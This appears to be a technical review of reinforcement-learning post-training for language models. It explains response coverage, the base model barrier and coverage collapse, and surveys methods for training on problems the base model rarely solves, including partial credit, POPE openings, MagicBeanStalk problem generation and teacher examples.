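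They then ran GRPO with a budget of 102,400 attempts per run. When the switch appeared in one of every 23 pretraining decisions that followed two failures, 21 of 30 runs learned it. When it appeared in one in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training even cut the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards. This limit came from the budget, since 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at one in 232 when given four or eight times as many attempts.

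The best predictor of whether a run would learn the switch was the expected number of groups with at least one hammer win, calculated from the base model before training. An expected count of about 35 gave a run an even chance of learning it, and about 80 gave it a 90% chance. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of a hammer win, reaching 35 would take about 4,400 groups of eight attempts. At 0.001%, it would take about 440,000. The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe (a lower learning rate raised it two- to threefold), and the largest model had only 85 million parameters.

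*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in larger models. Before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning made a target text more likely in some copies of a model and less likely in others. Only the copies that already tended to produce the text learned to produce it reliably. On a reasoning task, a model fine-tuned on the correct derivation reached about 85%, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%. The paper describes this as a strict threshold, but the runs had a fixed budget, so the models that failed might only have needed much more training.

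### Averaging the cost over problems

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define a model's response coverage as

C = the average of 1/p over all problems.

C is the average number of tries that the model needs for a first correct answer. If p is 0.5 on one problem and 0.001 on another, the average success rate is about 25%, but C is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501. Raising p to 1 on the easy problem would double the average success rate but lower C only to 500.5. Raising p to 0.01 on the hard problem would barely change the average success rate but would lower C to 51.

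Response coverage also limits how often repeated sampling can fail. The chance that N answers to a randomly chosen problem are all wrong is at most C/N. But C is hard to measure. If a model has failed all 64 attempts at a problem, 1/p could be 100 or a billion, and a single problem with p = 0 makes C infinite.

A cleverer training method can reduce the number of answers that the verifier must mark, but it may not reduce the number of samples that the model must generate. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the two separately. They use a stricter version of coverage, based on the worst case instead of the average. In their framework, any algorithm may need about as many samples as this coverage figure, unless a strong KL penalty keeps the target model close to the base model. The number of marked answers can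 be much smaller if the algorithm carefully chooses which answers to mark, which helps when marking is slow or expensive.

### The base model barrier

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculate how much training such problems require for a simplified language model. An answer has N tokens, each chosen from k options, and each problem has exactly one correct answer. The model scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of fixed features, then applies softmax. Training changes only these weights, which is like training only the last layer of a language model.

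They also assume a margin condition. Some set of weights must score the correct next token at least γ higher than every alternative whenever all earlier tokens are correct. Because the weights and features have limited size, a larger γ means that right and wrong tokens are easier to tell apart.

The training method is a form of REINFORCE that learns only from correct answers. For each problem, it tries the current model first. If that answer is wrong, it draws more answers from an even mixture of the base model and random text until one is right or it reaches a limit. Where the base model's success rate is at least α, raising it to 1 − ε takes about

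(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

marked answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. Roughly speaking, this kind of model has to correct only about 1/γ² mistakes, and finding a correct answer to learn from takes about 1/α tries each time. For a target error of 1%, the bracket is 110 when α is 10%, 200 when α is 1%, and 10,100 when α is 0.01%. A low success rate therefore adds little until it falls below the target error. After that, the cost grows almost in proportion to 1/α.

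#### The likelihood quantile

The base model's success rate varies from problem to problem in real problem sets. Training can reach an average error of ε without solving roughly the hardest fraction ε of the problems. The likelihood quantile is the base model's success rate on the hardest remaining problem.

Suppose the base model's success rate on a set of 100 problems is 50% for 90 of them, 1% for seven, and no better than that of random text for the last three. If the answers to those three are each 20 tokens long, with 10 options per token, random text is correct on average once in 10²⁰ tries.

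| Target error | Likelihood quantile | Average tries per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 2 |
| 5% | 1% | 100 |
| 2% | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ |

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the jump in the last row the base model barrier. In general, random text is correct once in k^N tries, so the number of tries needed beyond the barrier can grow exponentially with answer length.

They prove that, in the worst case, no method that uses only the base model and outcome rewards can avoid this requirement. Better pretraining doesn't remove it either. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) worked examples, no pretraining method can guarantee a likelihood quantile better than that of random text. With many more examples, ordinary pretraining already reduces the error to about ε, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to improve.

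#### How far this applies to real models

Assuming a single correct answer makes the barrier look higher than it is. A model that gives each token of a particular 1,000-token solution a 99% probability would write that exact text about once in 23,000 tries. But it could still solve the problem most of the time, because many other texts would also pass the check.

The lower bound is also a worst-case result, so it shows that some sets of problems are this hard, but not that mathematics or programming is. It allows for problems whose solutions reveal nothing useful about the others, but in practice, training on easier problems can make a real model more likely to produce the steps that harder ones need, as seems to have happened with the artificial language.

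In the key-and-hammer experiments, learning also spread between problems. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine types of obstacle, yet its probability of switching tools there rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned from the other obstacles to switch after a failure. The base model's success rate on a problem therefore doesn't by itself determine how much training the model needs to learn it.

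Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu illustrate the barrier with a simulation in which answers have 128 tokens with 32 options each. The prompts fall into 32 clusters, and the base model's success rate was below 10⁻¹² on four of them. Training with outcome rewards on about four million sampled answers did not improve the model on those four. This is unsurprising, because the expected number of successes was far below one, and each cluster had mostly its own parameters, so the model could carry over little from the other clusters.

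They also sampled 64 answers per problem on MATH-500 from Qwen3-8B and its pretrained version. They took both models' zero scores on the hardest problems as a sign that post-training had not extended the range of problems the model could solve. But 64 failures in a row don't rule out a success rate of 1%. The sampling settings also excluded unlikely tokens, which can reduce a small success rate to zero.

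Pretraining may also prepare models better than the worst case suggests. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coverage Principle* that next-token prediction tends to produce models with good coverage. In their analysis, coverage generalises faster than the usual prediction loss and, unlike the loss, does so at a rate that doesn't depend on answer length. This may help explain why prediction loss can be a poor guide to how well a model will do after further training.

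### Why a reward for each token removes the exponential

An outcome reward gives no information until the whole answer is correct. If the verifier marks every token, the model can keep the correct beginning of an answer and search only for the next token. With 10 options per token, random search takes about 10 tries at each position, so a 20-token answer takes about 200 tries instead of 10²⁰. In the theory, for an answer of N tokens with k options per token, the worst-case number of marks falls from about (k^N + 1/ε)/γ² to about (Nk + 1/ε)/γ².

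When each token is rewarded, learning depends on the probability of the least likely token in the correct answer, given a correct beginning, rather than the probability of the whole answer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu use this to define a token-level likelihood quantile. A model that makes each of 20 choices correctly half the time has a success rate of about one in a million, but it needs only about 40 tries if each choice is graded. In their simulation, token rewards raised the average success rate on the four clusters where outcome rewards had failed. Foster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for their own framework, in which step-by-step exploration can rely on coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers, under additional assumptions.

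This is a strong argument for process rewards in principle, but it assumes a perfect verifier that checks each token against the one correct text. Such a verifier provides almost as much information as a worked solution. Real process rewards score steps that can take many valid forms, and the scores are sometimes wrong. A step can also be valid without bringing the solution any closer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn accurate process rewards efficiently.

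*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcome rewards needs no more data than learning from process rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. This only appears to conflict with the case for process rewards, because the theorem assumes data with good coverage, which is missing when the model almost never succeeds. The theorem also concerns how much data a learner needs, whereas the barrier concerns how many attempts it takes to find a correct answer.

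Jia and colleagues also show that, given a verifier or the ability to finish partial answers, a developer can build process rewards from outcomes. Each step's reward is its advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance that a chosen model will finish the answer correctly. This helps when that model sometimes succeeds from a partial solution, but if it never succeeds from any point, every step's advantage is zero.

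### How training can lose good coverage

Online training draws its samples from the current model, so good coverage at the start helps only if it lasts. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can make the best answers extremely rare while the average reward keeps rising, which they call coverage collapse.

Their illustration has a single problem with 102 possible answers.

| Answer | Reward | Starting probability |
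|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 6.25% |
| Good | 0.8 | 33.3% |
| 100 useless answers | 0 | 60.4% in total |

REINFORCE changes each answer's logit by its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. The average reward starts at 0.33, so with a step size of 1, the best answer's logit rises by 0.0625 × 0.67 = 0.042 and the good answer's by 0.333 × 0.47 = 0.157. The good answer's logit rises almost four times as much because the model produces that answer more often. After softmax rescales the probabilities, the best answer becomes slightly less likely, even though the average reward rises.

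As this continues, the model comes to give mostly the good answer, and the average reward levels off near 0.8. By then the best answer is too rare to have much effect on training. At a probability of 0.1%, for example, its logit would rise by only about 0.0002 per step. The calculation uses exact gradients, so this slow growth isn't due to unlucky sampling. In the simulation, which included a KL penalty, REINFORCE took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99.

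The KL penalty doesn't prevent the collapse, because it has to be weak enough to let the model move far from the base model. A penalty that weak has little effect until the best answer has already become very rare. A strong penalty would protect the best answer but also keep the model close to the base model. With β = 1.28, the best trade-off between reward and penalty would give an average reward of only 0.47.

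#### How severe is the worst case?

The theorem uses rewards of 1, 1 − 3ε and 0, where ε is the shortfall from perfect reward that the developer will accept. The base model starts with C = 6, so it finds the best answer once in six tries. Even so, the number of steps needed to get within ε of perfect reward and stay there grows exponentially with 1/√ε.

The guaranteed delay depends heavily on ε. At the largest learning rate the theorem allows, the proven minimum for a shortfall of 1% is about one step with a KL penalty and 16 without one, and neither is an obstacle. For a shortfall of 0.1%, the minimum is about 680 steps with a penalty and more than 10²⁵ without. But in that case the two competing answers have rewards of 1 and 0.997, and few developers would care which one the model gives. Actual delays can be longer than these minimums, as the simulation shows.

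The mechanism also requires an answer that earns partial reward. With 0/1 rewards and a separate logit for each answer, the average reward on a single problem equals the success rate, so exact training can't raise one while lowering the other. The theorem therefore applies more naturally to graded rewards, such as the share of tests a program passes, than to math problems marked right or wrong.

Coverage can still get worse under 0/1 rewards when several problems share parameters. In the example where two problems start at 1% success each and end at 60% and 0.1%, C rises from 100 to about 501 even though the average success rate improves. Interference between problems would cause that loss, and the theorem excludes it by design.

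### Resetting the reference model

Huang and colleagues propose using a strong KL penalty but regularly replacing the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. Each round then improves modestly on the previous one, and over many rounds the model can move as far from the base model as necessary.

An ideal round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales, as in the formula behind DPO. The best answer has the largest multiplier, so its probability never falls. Applying this rule to the 102 answers with β = 1.28 gives the following.

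| Rounds | Best answer | Good answer | Useless answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 33.3% | 60.4% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 45.7% | 44.3% | 0.47 |
| 10 | 47.1% | 52.7% | 0.2% | 0.89 |
| 20 | 81.0% | 19.0% | practically 0 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 99.0% | 1.0% | practically 0 | 1.00 |

After T ideal rounds, the average reward is within β × ln(C)/T of the maximum. Because of the logarithm, a base model with C = 501 needs only about three and a half times as many rounds as one with C = 6. It still needs far more samples, because the bound on samples for the paper's simplified version of PPO grows in proportion to C.

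Real training only approximates each round. If the approximation is close enough, the model keeps at least half of the base model's success rate on most problems throughout training. Over 100 rounds, this guarantee covers at least 79% of problems and allows large losses on the rest. In the simulation, the average reward reached 0.99 after 2,911 steps with the reference reset every 100 steps, and after 520 steps with it reset every 10.

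The full guarantees cover simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, and the method behind Moonshot AI's Kimi models. They assume a model with frozen features and a reward that is a weighted sum of those features. They also treat each answer as a single unit. Real training changes the features, and small changes at each token can add up to a very large change in the probability of a long answer.

In both coverage collapse and the measured fall in pass@256 during training, average performance improves while some correct answers become harder to find. The theorem doesn't show that the two have the same cause. Most of the models whose pass@256 fell were trained on many problems with right-or-wrong rewards, so interference between problems or noise from small samples could also explain the fall.

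ProRL reset its reference model and still lost more solvable problems than it gained. This doesn't refute the theory, which assumes a strong penalty and enough training in each round to come close to the ideal result. Huang and colleagues note that common recipes take only one to four update steps per round.

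## How can training begin where the base model never succeeds?

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that encouraging more varied answers did not help Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems it had failed 128 times each. With a bonus for randomness, the outputs became increasingly random, but the model solved no more problems than with plain GRPO. Looser clipping, which lets rare successes change the model more, had the same effect. Training for pass@k instead of pass@1 did worse than ordinary training. When the success rate p is very small, pass@k is roughly k × p, so training for it mostly rescales the same update.

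Developers therefore add something from outside the model:

| Help | What it adds | What the model still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | A separate mark for each test that a program passes | The whole solution |
| Partial solutions | The opening of a worked solution | The rest, and eventually the opening too |
| Related problems | New problems modelled on the hard ones | A solution to each new problem |
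| Teacher examples | Complete solutions to a few problems | Solutions to all the others |

The studies below define "never succeeds" by anything from 8 to 256 failures in a row, so the base model may still solve some of these problems occasionally.

### Partial credit

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a set of programming tasks. One part adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots that carry strips of coloured tape. Sun and colleagues invented a small text language for it with two kinds of instruction. One removes the first colour on the tape and uses it to choose the next step, and the other adds a colour to the end. In the main task, the model must write a program that accepts a tape only if it contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red.

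The prompt included the rules of the language, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct never passed all the tests on any problem in 128 tries. Plain GRPO on 742 such problems, with 16 answers each, made no progress. Sun and colleagues then split the training into two stages:

1. Reward each program with the share of tests it passes. Two failing programs can now get different rewards, so a group of failures can have nonzero advantages.
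2. Switch to a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 for anything else.

The first stage alone levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. One possible reason is that partial credit can reward programs that are no closer to working. For example, a program that rejects every tape still passes each test where rejection is correct.

After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%. The trained model also solved the 100 test problems of the same type. Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, a term for sudden success after a long period of apparent stagnation.

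Gradual improvement can produce a jump like this without a sudden discovery. Each training step sampled 768 programs, so even a success rate of 0.1% would yield a correct program in most steps. Suppose a model has a single parameter and its log-odds of success rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), as under Dr. GRPO, where p is the success rate. Going from 0.1% to 1% then takes about eight times as long as going from 1% to 50%. On an ordinary graph, the rise from 0.1% to 1% looks flat even though the model is improving throughout.

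The only outside help was the separate result for each test, which gives more information than a single pass or fail but contains no solution, so the model found the working programs through its own sampling. Sun and colleagues also trained the same model with each reward alone. Neither worked, which supports the two-stage method.

It's less clear that the model learned a new strategy. One failed answer from before training already included a plan to track how much of the colour sequence had matched so far. But the program left out required keywords and rejected the tape at the first wrong colour instead of continuing to search. After training, the model followed the same plan on that problem and wrote a correct program. Training may have taught it to use an unfamiliar language to carry out an idea it already had.

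Partial credit did not work on a harder task, which required adding colours to the front of the tape. The share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and no program passed every test. Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit on the main task, but only if the puzzles were similar enough. Practising on puzzles about repeating colour patterns led to near-complete success, but practising on similarly difficult ones about comparing binary numbers did not.

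#### What transferred

Sun and colleagues tested transfer in a separate experiment where the model wrote programs to predict the positions of bouncing objects. The base model already solved some of these problems, so training used the all-or-nothing reward from the start.

| Test problems | Fully correct programs after training |
|---|---|
| Same types and difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder | 50–75% |
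| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | under 10% |
| New combinations of practised skills | 60–70% |
| New kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic bouncing | near 0% |

Before training, the model had solved almost none of the combined problems, so it learned during training to combine skills it had practised separately. Its failure on new kinds of motion suggests that it did not learn a general method for such simulations. The experiment didn't use partial credit, so neither result shows how well a skill learned that way would transfer.

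### Partial solutions

Many hard problems become solvable once someone supplies the first few steps. POPE, which stands for Privileged On-Policy Exploration, works as follows:

1. Take a reference solution to each hard problem, such as one written by a person, and cut it at several evenly spaced points.
2. Find the shortest opening from which the base model reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
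3. Put the opening in the prompt and instruct the model to continue from it.
4. Run GRPO on an equal mix of problems with and without their openings, rewarding only the final answer.

Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems, using eight answers per group. The table gives results on these training problems when the model gets no help.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
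| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Plain GRPO | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Imitating the full reference solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Imitating the openings and the base model's successful continuations | 5.1% | 24.5% |

So the model did learn to solve many of the problems unaided. But plain GRPO, which gave the model no help, raised pass@16 by 25 points, compared with 35 for POPE. Even before training, the model solved some of the problems when Qu and colleagues sampled it again, although it had failed each of them 128 times. At an average success rate of 0.6%, about one in twenty groups of eight attempts would contain a correct answer, which was apparently enough for training to begin.

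The openings helped much more when the training set also included easy problems. Adding 1,000 of them cut plain GRPO's pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6% to 2.2%, while POPE still reached 14.0%. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to interference, in which updates from problems the model can already solve hold back progress on the others. Each hard problem may also have come up less often in training because the set was larger. Qu and colleagues didn't select the easy problems for having steps in common with the hard ones.

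#### Does the model learn the supplied ideas?

POPE never trains the model to reproduce the opening, and training it to imitate the same material worked much worse. Ideas from the reference solution can still enter the model's own answers, because the model may restate or rework the supplied steps in its output, and GRPO reinforces that text if the final answer is correct.

Qu and colleagues tested the effect of instructing the model not to repeat or refer to the opening. It solved more problems when given the opening, but fewer without it, than with the normal instruction. On an inequality problem, the model trained with the normal instruction later used some ideas from the reference solution without seeing it. The model thus learned from the reward when to use ideas that came partly from the reference solution.

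Results on new problems are a better test of what the model learned in general. A model trained with POPE scored 37.8% on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 31.0% for one trained with plain GRPO, and 53.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 49.6%. Both tests are small, so these gains are only modest evidence. Help during training doesn't always carry over to new problems. Yang's small run with an 8-billion-parameter model did not show that supplying problem setups during training improved results on them.

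#### Adjusting the amount of help

As the model improves, an opening of fixed length can make a problem too easy. Beliaev therefore adjusts the length during training to keep the average success rate near 50%. An initial test estimates how much of the reference solution the model needs. Every ten steps, the method shortens the openings if the recent success rate is above 50% and lengthens them if it is below. Harder problems get slightly longer openings than easier ones. During the last fifth of training, a falling limit on length reduces all openings to nothing, so the model finishes training without them.

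Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems and tested it without help on 1,000 others. Every method used the same amount of training compute, not counting the initial tests.

| Training | pass@1 on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| Plain GRPO | 30.1% |
| Imitating the reference solutions, then GRPO | 33.1% |
| Openings of fixed length | 36.2% |
| Openings shortened on a fixed schedule | 36.8% |
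| Openings adjusted to the success rate | 48.2% |

The fixed and adjusted openings came from the same solutions, so the difference of about 12 points comes from adjusting the length. The exact target matters less, since targets of 37.5% and 62.5% gave similar results (46.5% and 46.7%). Pass@16 on the held-out problems also rose, from 35.1% with plain GRPO to 56.3%, so the method increased the number of problems the model could solve in 16 tries, not just its single-try accuracy on those it could already solve.

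Among the problems that the base model failed in all 16 tries, the final model solved about 17% on a single try and 22% within 16 tries. If these were mostly lucky answers, the 16-try figure would be much higher than the single-try figure. But Beliaev gives no matching figures for plain GRPO or for new samples from the base model, so we can't tell how many of these problems required the openings.

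The reference solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and may have helped in ways other than adjusting difficulty. A long solution can reach its answer well before the end, so a long opening might include the answer. The held-out results are therefore stronger evidence than success on the training problems. Beliaev also tested Qwen3 with its thinking mode turned off, so openings in R1's style may have partly restored a way of reasoning the model had already learned.

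### Related problems built from hard ones

A problem too hard for training can still show which skills the model needs to practise. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) first tested this idea by changing only the prompt. They chose 98 problems on which gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, had given eight complete answers, all wrong. Stronger models solved the problems, and Lu and colleagues extracted an outline of each solution's main reasoning steps and how they fit together.

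For each hard problem, Lu and colleagues then created an easier one that used some of the same steps, and added it to the prompt with its worked solution. With these examples, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once and answered correctly 46.9% of the time on average. This suggests the model could carry out most of the reasoning once it had seen a relevant example. They didn't test an unrelated example or retry these 98 problems without one. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the successes, because when the model retried a larger set of problems that it had failed eight times, it solved only 9.5% of them.

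MagicBeanStalk uses the same idea to generate training problems:

1. Have a stronger model solve a hard problem, and keep the solution if its final answer is correct.
2. Break the problem into two or three easier ones, and break those down further if possible. Keep a set of easier problems only if showing their solutions helps at least one test model solve the harder problem.
3. Write new, harder versions of the simplest problems, then combine them step by step into a new problem with the same structure as the original.
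4. Keep the new problems that the model in training solves between one and seven times in eight, with at least one complete correct answer within the token limit.
5. Run GRPO on these problems, rewarding only the final answer.

Lu and colleagues compared this with asking the same stronger models to write variations of each hard problem directly. After training, they retested gpt-oss-120b on about 1,250 hard problems that it had failed eight times.

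| Model | Problems solved at least once in eight tries | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, new samples | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| Trained on direct variations | 23.2% | 7.0% |
| Trained on MagicBeanStalk problems | 25.0% | 8.5% |

Both methods improved the model on the original problems, though training used only new ones. The 1.8-point difference in problems solved could easily be due to chance. MagicBeanStalk has a clearer advantage in generating usable problems. It produced them from 74.7% of the hard problems, compared with 43.8% for direct variations.

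It also raised the model's average on eight mathematics benchmarks from 61.2% to 69.8% with a limit of 16,000 tokens, compared with 66.8% for direct variations. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, its gain over the base model shrank to 1.5 points. Much of the improvement therefore came from finishing answers sooner. On 47 harder competition problems, the gain remained at the higher limit, with accuracy rising from 16.2% to 27.1%.

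The stronger models supplied the structure of the problems and the reference answers, but gpt-oss-120b had to find the solutions itself. Comparing the method with direct variations shows what the more elaborate construction adds, but both depend on the same stronger models. Training on existing problems of suitable difficulty gave a benchmark average of 67.0%. Lu and colleagues don't report how the model trained that way did on the original hard problems, so any well-chosen training set might have produced some of the improvement there.

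### Teacher examples

The method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* gives the model complete solutions to imitate, but only for a few problems. It repeats three steps for three rounds:

1. Sample up to 256 answers to each training problem, and group the problems by how many tries the model needs for its first success.
2. Select 20 to 43 problems that the model solves only after dozens of tries or not at all. A teacher model writes solutions to them, and the developers fine-tune the model on these.
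3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes the hardest group, and usually enough easier ones to give mixed groups of answers.

The study applied the method to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Averaged across models and benchmarks, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The study also counted 538 cases in which a base model failed a test problem in all 256 tries. After training, the models solved 226 of these, but the total number of such failures fell to 350, which implies that they failed 38 cases the base models had solved.

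These counts are less reliable than they look. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model's benchmark scores imply 53 unsolved problems, but the study reports 86. The study also reports two different pass@1 scores for the trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, 63.9% and 46.1%.

The comparison can't show how much the models learned from reward and how much from the teacher, because the study includes no run with teacher examples but without GRPO, and none with the same selection of problems but without a teacher. Each model saw only 60 to 103 teacher solutions in total, none to the test problems, so it can't simply have copied the new solutions. But a few dozen examples may be enough to teach a model to finish its answers and put them in the required format.

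Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of AIME 2024 problems when given 256 tries at each, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved 16.7%, and the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 46.7%. The two newer models can write long reasoning, so a token limit or an answer-format rule may have hidden much of their ability.

Qwen3-8B improved without a teacher. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, compared with 33.3% for the teacher-guided method. Ordinary training also scored higher on MATH500 (96.4% against 94.8%), but the teacher-guided model scored higher on AIME 2024 (50.0% against 36.7%).
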